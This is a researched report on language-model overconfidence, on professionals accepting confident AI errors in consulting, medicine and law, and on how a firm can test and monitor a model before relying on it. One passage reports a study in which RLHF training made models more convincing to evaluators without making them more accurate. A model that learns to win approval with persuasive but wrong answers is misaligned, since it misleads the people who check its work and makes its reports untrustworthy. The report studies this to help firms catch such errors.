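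On this measure, newer models are mostly better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the error fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus's error rose slightly from 0.124 in version 4.1 to 0.141 in version 4.5, then fell to 0.069 in version 4.6. But the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration. A human tester did better than any of the models.

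Models also seem to have become more consistent when they judge texts. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models decide whether a text was faithful to its source. The latest commercial models' verdicts agreed with their stated confidence better than earlier models' verdicts did. This consistency is useful in an LLM judge, but it doesn't prove that the verdicts are right.

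*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. The averages hide this overconfidence on hard questions, which matters more for specialist work.

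In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They also stated how likely the guess was to fall within one, five, ten or 20 years of the truth, which varied the difficulty without changing the subject. Official life tables supplied the real probability. For the one-year range, the hardest version, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the real probability was under 10%. Models that reason before answering did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others.

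A model probably sounds sure when it is wrong because its confidence changes less than its accuracy as questions get harder. Suppose a model states about 90% confidence in every answer, but is right 97% of the time on routine insurance questions and 60% of the time on specialist ones. A firm that checked its confidence only on routine work would conclude that the model was underconfident, even though it is overconfident on specialist questions.

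Two studies of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the problem persisted in 2026. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models on answering questions from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried among other material. Not all leading models therefore show the same gap.

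The other study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), used much harder questions. A more powerful setting, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it settled 10%. Settling a tenth of such problems is remarkable, but the forecasts were of little use. Part of the gap arises because picking problems with high estimates tends to pick those with overestimates. A firm faces the same risk if it lets a model select cases based on its own estimates of what it can handle.

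Evidence from the professions is more limited. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found overconfidence in every model family. Larger models were generally more accurate but not better calibrated, and no change to the prompt reliably fixed the overconfidence. Much of the testing used small models, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

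*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about any confidence figure a model states. The model produces the figure as text, and it learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. "95% sure" can therefore be as much a matter of style as the rest of the answer. The improvement in recent models shows that training can narrow the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

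A firm can correct for overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its past accuracy. If answers given with 98% confidence are right 82% of the time, the firm can read 98% as 82%. But this works only if the model's confidence varies. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with 90% to 100% confidence, so the correction would assign almost every answer the same 82%, and the firm still wouldn't know which were wrong.

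## Why do professionals let confident errors through?

Professionals let confident errors through mainly because they judge work by signs such as coherence, length and citations, which a model can produce even when its answer is wrong. A full check would catch more errors, but it can use up much of the time the model saved. In experiments, consultants and doctors did worse when the AI's advice was wrong, even after training in how to use AI. But professionals make many mistakes without AI too, and in one recent study doctors did better with a fallible model than alone.

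### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

For one part of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants a case they had designed to defeat GPT-4. In the case, a chief executive wanted to know which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The consultants got a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders. The interviews included details that changed the meaning of the figures, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

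The researchers assigned the consultants at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it:

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

A manager who judged these reports by how well they were argued would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

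The training consisted of videos and documents about using GPT-4 effectively. It may have made results worse, although the 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On another set of 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, the same training slightly improved people's work. The training taught people how to get more out of the model, which is a different skill from knowing when to distrust it.

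The researchers picked a task on which GPT-4 would fail, so the drop of 14 to 25 points isn't typical of consulting work. A current model might well solve that task, but the consultants' behaviour is less likely to have changed. Their firm, Boston Consulting Group, hires about 1% of applicants and uses similar cases in its job interviews, yet many of the consultants accepted a wrong answer to a kind of problem they knew well.

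### Longer answers and better arguments

Readers without specialist training make the same mistake. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

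The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers sounded uncertain. Readers' trust moved closer to the model's confidence, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on the model's internal confidence indicating whether an answer is right, which it often doesn't on hard questions.

Training can make wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested evaluators who had a few minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate. The share of incorrect answers they approved rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on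 programming tasks.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Its accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. Since those 2024 models, developers have come to rely more on rewards that a program can check. But a legal memo or a treatment plan still needs an evaluator, who can reward the wrong thing when hurried.

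### Doctors who saw planted errors

The most direct evidence from a profession comes from trials in which researchers put mistakes into an AI model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and were free to consult ChatGPT. The group that got suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases scored significantly lower than the group that got error-free suggestions.

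The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 73.3% for the group that saw errors and 84.9% for the other. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Both groups had ChatGPT, so some of the gap must be help that the second group received and the first did not. AI-Rx treats the difference as harm done by AI, but the trial had no third group working without ChatGPT, so it can't separate the harm from the help.

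In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with a language model. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with the model. Doctors who had the right answer gave it up in about 35% of cases where the model was wrong, and doctors who had the wrong answer kept it in about 36% of cases where the model was right. So these doctors trusted the model too much in some cases and too little in others, and their main difficulty was telling when to trust it.

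When the model's advice included a supporting citation, doctors were more likely to adopt a correct answer (77%, versus 34% without one) but much less likely to resist an incorrect one (35%, versus 92%). On those figures, citations raise doctors' accuracy by 43 points when only the model is right and lower it by 57 points when only the doctor is right, so they help overall only if the model is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. The model probably meets that threshold on routine questions but may not on specialist ones. The answers with citations may also have been to different kinds of questions, in which case the citations don't explain the whole difference.

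Less experienced doctors have the most to gain from a model but may be the least able to catch its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

Similar results from before language models suggest that the problem isn't specific to chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated scoring system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists developed this much trust after ten good suggestions,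 and a professional using a current model may see hundreds.

There seem to be no trials of this kind with practising lawyers, auditors or underwriters. The closest in law is the trial with 127 law students, in which those who used a reasoning model without retrieval handed in work that contained invented material.

### Training, warnings and displayed confidence

So far, training has not reliably stopped professionals from accepting AI errors. The consultants who were taught to prompt GPT-4 did no better than those who weren't. All 44 physicians in the trial in Pakistan had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it did not fully protect them from these errors.

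Explanations haven't solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when pictures explained the system's reasoning. An explanation can help a reader who has time to test it, but it also makes the output look better supported.

Displaying a confidence rating for each case has done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw two warnings:

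1. A general figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks.
2. A rating of the recommendation in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and the researchers averaged them.

The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show which of the two warnings caused the improvement. The rating for each case seems the more likely cause, because a general figure doesn't help physicians decide which recommendations to doubt.

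Real errors may also be harder for such a system to detect than planted ones. Researchers chose these errors and inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models may often have been able to recognize them. If all the models make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will be green, and the doctor may trust the wrong answer more than they would have without the light.

### Why full checks are rare

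In GDPval, reviewing a model's work took about a quarter as long as doing the task. That was enough time to judge whether the work was good, but tracing every figure and quotation to its source would take longer, and a reviewer may have to redo most of the task to find an omission. If a full check takes 90% as long as the work itself, using the model saves almost no time, so a busy firm will be tempted to skim the work or check only a sample.

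Spot checks work badly when errors are rare. If a brief has 20 citations and one is invented, a reviewer who looks up five of them has a 25% chance of finding it.

Professionals who count only their own costs may be right to skip checking AI output. Suppose looking up 20 citations takes a lawyer two hours and costs $600. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, looked at US court decisions that ordered a payment after a lawyer relied on material invented by AI. The median payment was $3,000. At that amount, checking saves the lawyer money on average only if the chance of being caught with an invented citation is above 20% (600/3,000). If being caught would cost the lawyer a job worth $150,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. This calculation leaves out the client, who may lose much more than the lawyer.

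Reviewers also pay less attention when errors become rare. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 20 of 100 memos, and a reviewer who expects errors catches 16. A better model makes serious errors in only five, but after weeks of clean memos the reviewer catches one. Four errors get through either way. These numbers are invented, but a firm could buy a much better model and still send out as many bad memos as before.

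*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. Specialist work therefore tends to get the least scrutiny, even though it is the work most likely to need it.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best public record of errors that got past professionals, because the opposing side has a reason to check every citation and judges publish what went wrong. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most cases where this was only alleged. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

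Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill AI counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Many entries record only a warning, and 116 of the lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction. Courts that named the tool usually named ChatGPT, but in 30 to 40 entries the tool was a product sold to lawyers.

In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

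Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 cases, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, he has since found about a third more cases from before 2026. The third quarter's count is only 19% below the first quarter's, so late additions could remove much of the difference.

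The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers write with AI or how many invented citations have gone unnoticed.

### One brief, from draft to reprimand

The order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the federal district court for eastern North Carolina, describes the history of one brief in unusual detail. Derence Fivehouse sued over a change to the drugs covered by the US military's health programme. On 9 December 2025 he asked the court to add documents to the record. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with 30 years' experience, had until 30 December to reply.

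Renfer later testified that on 22 December he found he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. His office filed the brief the next day. It cited real decisions but attributed false quotations and holdings to them. One citation pointed to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors. Renfer admitted that he hadn't verified the quotations.

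Fivehouse found the errors and pointed them out in his next filing. Renfer told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and didn't mention AI. He didn't admit using it until a hearing in March 2026, when the judge went through the false quotations with him one by one. The judge didn't believe Renfer's account of the panic, because he'd had more than a week left to finish.

Renfer told the court he was leaving his job, and news reports say the Department of Justice fired him the next day. In May the judge publicly reprimanded him but imposed no fine, since losing the job had already cost him far more than the usual fine in such cases. In the same district, a public defender who had reported her own AI errors was simply allowed to file a corrected document.

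The judge also found Renfer's legal arguments valid, so a reader who knew this area of law could have agreed with every conclusion in the brief and still missed the false quotations. After the errors came to light, Renfer's office told its lawyers to personally check each quotation against the source. The judge argued that courts will have to impose harsher penalties until lawyers reliably check their work. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a $3,000 penalty gives a lawyer little reason to spend $600 on checking.

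### When a second check fails too

Renfer skipped the check, but other errors got past people whose job was to catch them. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with inaccurate citations, some of them invented by AI, after the opposing law firm found the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's explanation that its lawyers hadn't followed its AI policy and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors.

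In Delaware, a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute that turned out to contain invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers on the case had broken the rules but sanctioned only the other two. A reviewer who gets the work an hour before the deadline has little time to check it before signing.

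Judges also miss invented citations. Charlotin lists a Georgia criminal case in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented decisions. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that don't exist.

Chatbots can also invent evidence. Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer, gave ChatGPT a trial transcript and expected a "bulletproof summary", The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. He then filed an appeal on behalf of a man serving life in prison, quoting testimony from witnesses who don't exist. A citation checker wouldn't have caught this, because finding the error required comparing the summary with the transcript.

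The best-known case outside the courts is a 2025 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department for about A$440,000. The department had already published it when Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, counts this refund among the costs of AI errors that fall on people other than the developers.

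| Case | Who let the error through | What they missed | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivehouse | The government's lawyer | False quotations from real decisions | The lawyer lost his job, and the plaintiff and the court lost time |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The motion's authors and the firm's citation review | Inaccurate and invented citations | The firm, in reputation |
| Delaware brief | Three lawyers | Invented authorities | Two of the lawyers, in $3,000 sanctions |
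| New Mexico appeal | The defence lawyer | Invented witnesses | The lawyer, with a $5,000 fine, while the client's appeal went to a new lawyer |
| Georgia case | A prosecutor and a judge | Invented and misdescribed decisions | The prosecutor, with a six-month suspension from the state's Supreme Court |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte and the department | Invented references and a false quotation | Deloitte repaid one instalment, and taxpayers paid the rest |

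Equally well-documented cases from insurance, finance and medicine are hard to find. The best-known US lawsuits over automated decisions in health insurance, such as the one about UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, concern older prediction software. Errors in these fields can be harder to notice, so the lack of cases doesn't show that language models make fewer of them. When an underwriter accepts a bad recommendation, no opposing party checks the file, and the loss may appear years later as an ordinary claim. A doctor's mistake can look like the normal course of the disease.

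### Professionals also err without AI

A fair comparison sets errors made with AI against those professionals make on their own. The 46 physicians answered incorrectly 29% of the time without the model, and 15.5% of the consultants who worked without AI got their case wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States.

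With the model, the physicians' error rate fell to about 17%. Some of those errors were new, made when doctors replaced a right answer with the model's wrong one. A hospital that banned the model would prevent these errors but bring back a larger number of ordinary ones. The doctors accepted good advice about 64% of the time and bad advice about 35% of the time, so the model would help them on balance if it was right in more than about 36% of the disagreements where either the doctor or the model had the right answer.

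The consultants' case shows what happens below such a threshold. The model was wrong on the main point, most people working alone were right, and access to AI made the group perform worse. The threshold comes from one small study, and it will differ for reviewers who defer to AI more or less than these doctors did.

Human review can also remove some of a model's advantage. *AI Consilium* summarises randomised trials in which doctors with GPT-4 did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone, perhaps partly because they rejected good advice. In one trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

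A 17% error rate can still be worse than it sounds if the errors are all alike. Different doctors tend to make different mistakes, so a colleague may notice one doctor's error. But a model that misreads one exclusion in an insurer's standard policy may misread it in every claim, for every clerk who asks.

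## How should a firm test a model before relying on it?

A firm should test a model on the firm's own past cases, including enough hard ones to score separately. It should then run the model in the background while staff handle the same cases, before anyone acts on the model's answers. A high average score on a random sample is weak evidence, because even a few hundred random cases contain only a handful of hard ones. Language models can do much of the marking, but small marking errors badly distort the results of a strict test. US bank and insurance regulators have started asking about this kind of testing, mostly through nonbinding guidance.

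The example throughout is a model that drafts coverage decisions for a hypothetical insurer of small businesses. It reads the claim file and the policy, recommends paying the claim, denying it or asking for more information, and writes the reasons.

### How an average hides a cliff

Suppose 95% of the insurer's claims are routine, and the model gets 98% of them right. The other 5% are hard, perhaps because two policies overlap or the cause of the damage is disputed, and the model gets only 30% of those right. Its average is

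0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 30% = 94.6%

A model that was right 94.6% of the time on both kinds of claim would get the same score. If the insurer handles 20,000 claims a year, either model produces 1,080 wrong drafts. The first model produces 700 of them on the 1,000 hard claims, which may also be the largest and the most likely to end in court.

If a storm doubled the share of hard claims to 10%, the first model's average would fall to 91.2%.

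### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the insurer tests the model on n randomly chosen claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model has no failures in n test cases, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 cases without a failure support a claim of "below 1%". Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the upper limit on the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

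That conclusion applies only to the whole mix of claims. A random sample of 300 contains about 15 hard ones, and if the model handles all 15 correctly, the firm can conclude only that its failure rate on hard claims is below about 20% (the exact figure is 18%). A model that fails one hard claim in ten would get through all 15 without a failure about 21% of the time (0.9^15). Small pilots are even less informative, because a random sample of 50 claims would include two or three hard ones on average, and about one such sample in 13 would include none.

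To get 300 hard claims by random sampling, the insurer would have to test about 6,000. It is much cheaper to sort the claims first and sample each group separately. With a budget of 300 claims, the choices look like this:

| Sample | Routine claims | Hard claims | If all routine claims are clean | If all hard claims are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 285 | 15 | Below 1.1% | Below 20% |
| Half and half | 150 | 150 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
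| Mostly hard | 100 | 200 | Below 3% | Below 1.5% |

The even split makes the results slightly less precise for routine claims and much more precise for hard ones. The insurer can still calculate the overall average by weighting the two results 95 to 5.

Most tests will find some failures, and the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two. If the model fails 12 of the 150 hard claims (8%), its true failure rate could be as high as about 13%. Before it sees the results, the insurer should write down the highest failure rate it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse a near miss.

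The rule of three also assumes independent cases. Fifty claims from the same hailstorm under the same policy wording are closer to one test than to fifty.

### Choosing the cases

The insurer has to decide which claims are hard before testing the model on any of them. In several benchmarks, the hard cases were instead chosen because models failed them. The insurer can use facts that a claims handler knows at the start, such as whether an exclusion might apply, whether there is a second policy, or whether the customer has tenants.

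The overall score for a group of hard cases can hide a sharp drop on one type of case. When Akyürek and colleagues sorted PRBench's criteria into fine-grained topics, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on advanced corporate and international tax law, while Grok 4 scored 0.16. These models are old and the sorting was automatic, but the gap is a good reason to look at failures by type of claim. If most failures involve overlapping policies, the insurer should test more of those claims.

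Closed claims are the best source of test cases because they have all the problems of real files, such as contradictory letters and illegible invoices. The insurer must remove the final decision from each file and keep the test claims out of anything it uses to build the system. The easiest mistake is to give the model a searchable archive of past decisions that includes the test claims. The model can then look up the answers, so the test will measure its ability to search.

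The insurer will also need separate sets of claims for improving its instructions to the model and for the acceptance test. Each time staff adjust the instructions to fix a failure on a test claim, the model's result on that claim becomes weaker evidence of how it will handle new ones. Benchmark developers worry about this too, and Akyürek and colleagues keep a private set of questions to detect whether later models have trained on the public ones.

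### Writing the rubric

Practising claims experts should write the rubrics, since they know which errors cost money or harm customers. PRBench's rules for its contributors are a good starting point. Each criterion covers one point, can be marked true or false, and contains everything the marker needs to know. The expert first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then a number within that level. A separate group of experts accepted 93.9% of the finished criteria.

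Suppose a bakery claims $6,400 for flour ruined by a leaking pipe. The policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, the deductible is $1,000, and a plumber's report says that a joint failed suddenly. A short rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the policy covers the loss | +10 |
| Uses the plumber's report to rule out the slow-leak exclusion | +8 |
| Subtracts the deductible and offers $5,400 | +8 |
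| Explains how the owner can dispute the amount | +3 |
| Asks for documents that are already in the file | −4 |
| Wrongly tells the owner that accepting payment rules out any later claim for this leak | −10 |

A draft that meets all four positive criteria but includes the false statement about later claims scores 19 of 29 points, or 66%. If mould appears a month later, an owner who believed that statement might not claim money owed under the policy, even though the draft's score may look respectable. Heavy penalties make harmful errors visible in the score, but a draft can still offset them by meeting other criteria, so an acceptance test should fail any draft that contains one of the worst errors.

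Material hallucinations should also reduce the score to zero, so someone must check the draft's facts and quotations against the file as well as grade it against the rubric.

### Repeats, missing facts and a human baseline

The insurer should run each claim several times, because a model can get a case right once and wrong the next time, as the best models did on the underwriting benchmark. Benchmark scores also vary between runs. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran each model 16 times on *ProfBench*, NVIDIA's test of professional reports. GPT-5's finance score had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a one-point lead in a single run does not show that one model is better.

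Repeats don't add cases, though. If the insurer runs 100 claims three times each, the rule of three still applies to 100 claims, and a claim should count as failed if any of its attempts fails.

Some test claims should have no good answer. The insurer can make these from real files:

- **A missing fact.** Remove the plumber's report. The model should ask for it, since the decision depends on how long the pipe leaked.
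- **A false premise.** Leave the report in, but instruct the model to draft a denial "because the plumber found a long-standing leak". The model should point out that the report contradicts the instruction.

The complete file belongs in the test as well. Otherwise a model could pass by asking for more information every time.

Claims handlers should work through a sample of the same files, and the markers shouldn't know which drafts came from people. Without the handlers' results as a baseline, the insurer can't tell whether a failure rate of 8% on hard claims is worse than its current rate. The original decisions on the closed claims can't serve as the baseline if the experts used them to write the rubrics, because those decisions would then be right by definition.

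The human drafts also test the rubric. If several experienced handlers fail the same criterion, the experts should check whether the criterion is wrong before they count the failures against the handlers or the model.

### Can a language model do the marking?

With 300 claims, three attempts each and ten criteria per claim, the insurer needs 9,000 marks. An LLM judge can produce them in hours, but it is unclear how far the insurer can trust them.

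According to Scale AI, PRBench's judge, o4-mini, agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, since two people marking at random would agree half the time if half of all criteria were met. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Akyürek and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for the judge and 0.59 for the experts, though the experts were slightly ahead on another measure. The judge was about as good as a second expert, but the experts disagreed with each other on about one mark in five.

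In the clinical study by Ismail and colleagues, agreement was much higher, with three LLM judges matching the clinicians on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 marks. But the study had only five cases. Whenever at least two judges disagreed with a clinician, the clinician reviewed the mark and could change it, so the published figures are too high if they include those changes. The clinicians also marked 62% of the criteria as not met, so a judge that marked every criterion as not met would have agreed with them 62% of the time.

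Even 95% accuracy is too low for strict marking. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a draft meets, and its errors are independent. By the all-pass formula, a flawless draft passes with probability 0.95^n:

| Criteria in the rubric | Flawless drafts that pass |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 17 (the median for PRBench's legal questions) | 42% |
| 60 | 5% |

If an insurer checked each claim against ten criteria, the judge would wrongly fail 40% of a perfect model's drafts. With three judges voting, and if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of criteria, and 93% of flawless drafts would pass. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. A better safeguard is for a claims expert to re-mark every failed draft, at least among the hard claims.

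Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a failure that the judge misses makes the sample look clean. If the marking catches four out of five failures, finding none in 150 hard claims supports a failure rate below 2.5%, rather than below 2%. The expert should also re-mark some of the passes.

### Bias in LLM judges

An LLM judge can also favour one model over another. For ProfBench, professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks and marked answers from three models. Wang and colleagues then had dozens of LLM judges mark the same answers. A judge's bias towards a model is the share of criteria the judge passes minus the share the humans pass, in percentage points. The bias index is the judge's highest bias towards any of the three models minus its lowest.

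| Judge | Bias on OpenAI's o3 | Bias on DeepSeek-R1 | Bias on xAI's Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | +2.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | 0.3 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 favoured its own developer, as people usually expect. It was fair to OpenAI's o3 but marked the other developers' models about five points too harshly. But GPT-4.1 nano, also from OpenAI, was far too harsh on o3. Choosing a judge from a different developer therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and the insurer has to measure the bias.

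A low bias index can also mislead. GPT-4.1 scored all three models about five points too high, with almost no difference between them. That error is harmless when a firm is choosing between models, but it is a serious problem when the firm is deciding whether one meets a fixed standard.

The judges were also much weaker in some fields. On a scale where random marking scores about 50 and perfect agreement with the humans scores 100, GPT-5 at high effort scored 90 in physics but 69 in finance. In a check on 1,127 marks, human experts agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.91. PRBench's finding that a judge is as good as a second expert may therefore be partly due to how often its experts disagreed. Clearer criteria may also explain why ProfBench's experts agreed more, since reviewers flagged 41% of its criteria for improvement during the writing.

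All these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Cost is a poor reason not to check, since Wang and colleagues got the same overall result from a small open model costing $0.70 as from Gemini 2.5 Pro at $41. The insurer could have experts mark 100 drafts by hand, half of them on difficult claims, and compare several judges against those marks before choosing one.

### Running silently beside staff

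A model that passes the acceptance test should next work on live claims without anyone relying on it. In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the model drafts a decision on each new claim while a claims handler decides the same claim without seeing the draft. The insurer then compares the two decisions. If handlers could see the drafts, some would adopt the model's mistakes, and the comparison would overstate their agreement with the model.

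When the model and the handler reach different decisions on a claim, a third person should judge which decision was right without knowing which one came from the model. That person should also review some of the claims on which the two agree, because both can miss the same exclusion.

A silent run has to last long enough to include enough hard claims. If the insurer handles 200 claims a week and 5% are hard, it sees ten hard claims a week and needs 15 weeks to collect 150. It could shorten the run by silently testing the model on every hard claim in the company and only a sample of the routine ones.

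The silent run also shows the insurer whether its acceptance test predicted real performance. Tests can overstate performance, as happened with EvolutionIQ's 50-claim pilot and the simulated patients in the British experiment on medical advice. If the insurer's model fails 3% of hard claims in the acceptance test and 15% in the silent run, the test claims were probably tidier than real ones, and the insurer should rebuild the test before going further.

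To measure how the drafts affect staff decisions, the insurer could give drafts to half its handlers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' final decisions. Silent running can't measure this because staff don't see the drafts.

### Monitoring and retesting

After launch, the insurer loses its independent comparison, because handlers see the model's draft first. Complaints are a poor replacement, because customers whose claims the insurer wrongly denies may complain, but few will report that it paid them too much.

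A monthly sample works better. Suppose experts decide 50 hard claims a month without seeing the drafts, and the insurer investigates whenever the model fails four or more. If the true failure rate is 2%, this raises a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the rate rises to 10%, there is about a 75% chance of an alarm in the first month. The same alarm on 50 random claims would be almost useless, because only two or three of them would be hard.

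The insurer should also track the share of hard claims, because a new product or a change in policy wording can make the work harder even if the model stays the same.

Each model update needs a new test, because newer models don't always do better, as PRBench's legal leaderboard shows. The insurer should ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the test is finished. It should compare the two versions claim by claim, not just by average score. If the new version fixes 12 failures and introduces four, the average improves, but the insurer may prefer to wait if all four are wrongful denials. The insurer should also run the test after a change to the instructions or the document search, which can do as much damage as a new model.

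An insurer also needs to replace its test claims. Wang and colleagues keep half of ProfBench private so that models can't train on it. An insurer could retire a third of its test claims each year and add recent ones.

### What US bank regulators require

The main US guidance on validating bank models doesn't cover language models. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced guidance from 2011. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how banks should develop, validate and monitor models that turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

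The guidance isn't enforceable either, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Language models are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to every bank, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The regulators also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative AI.

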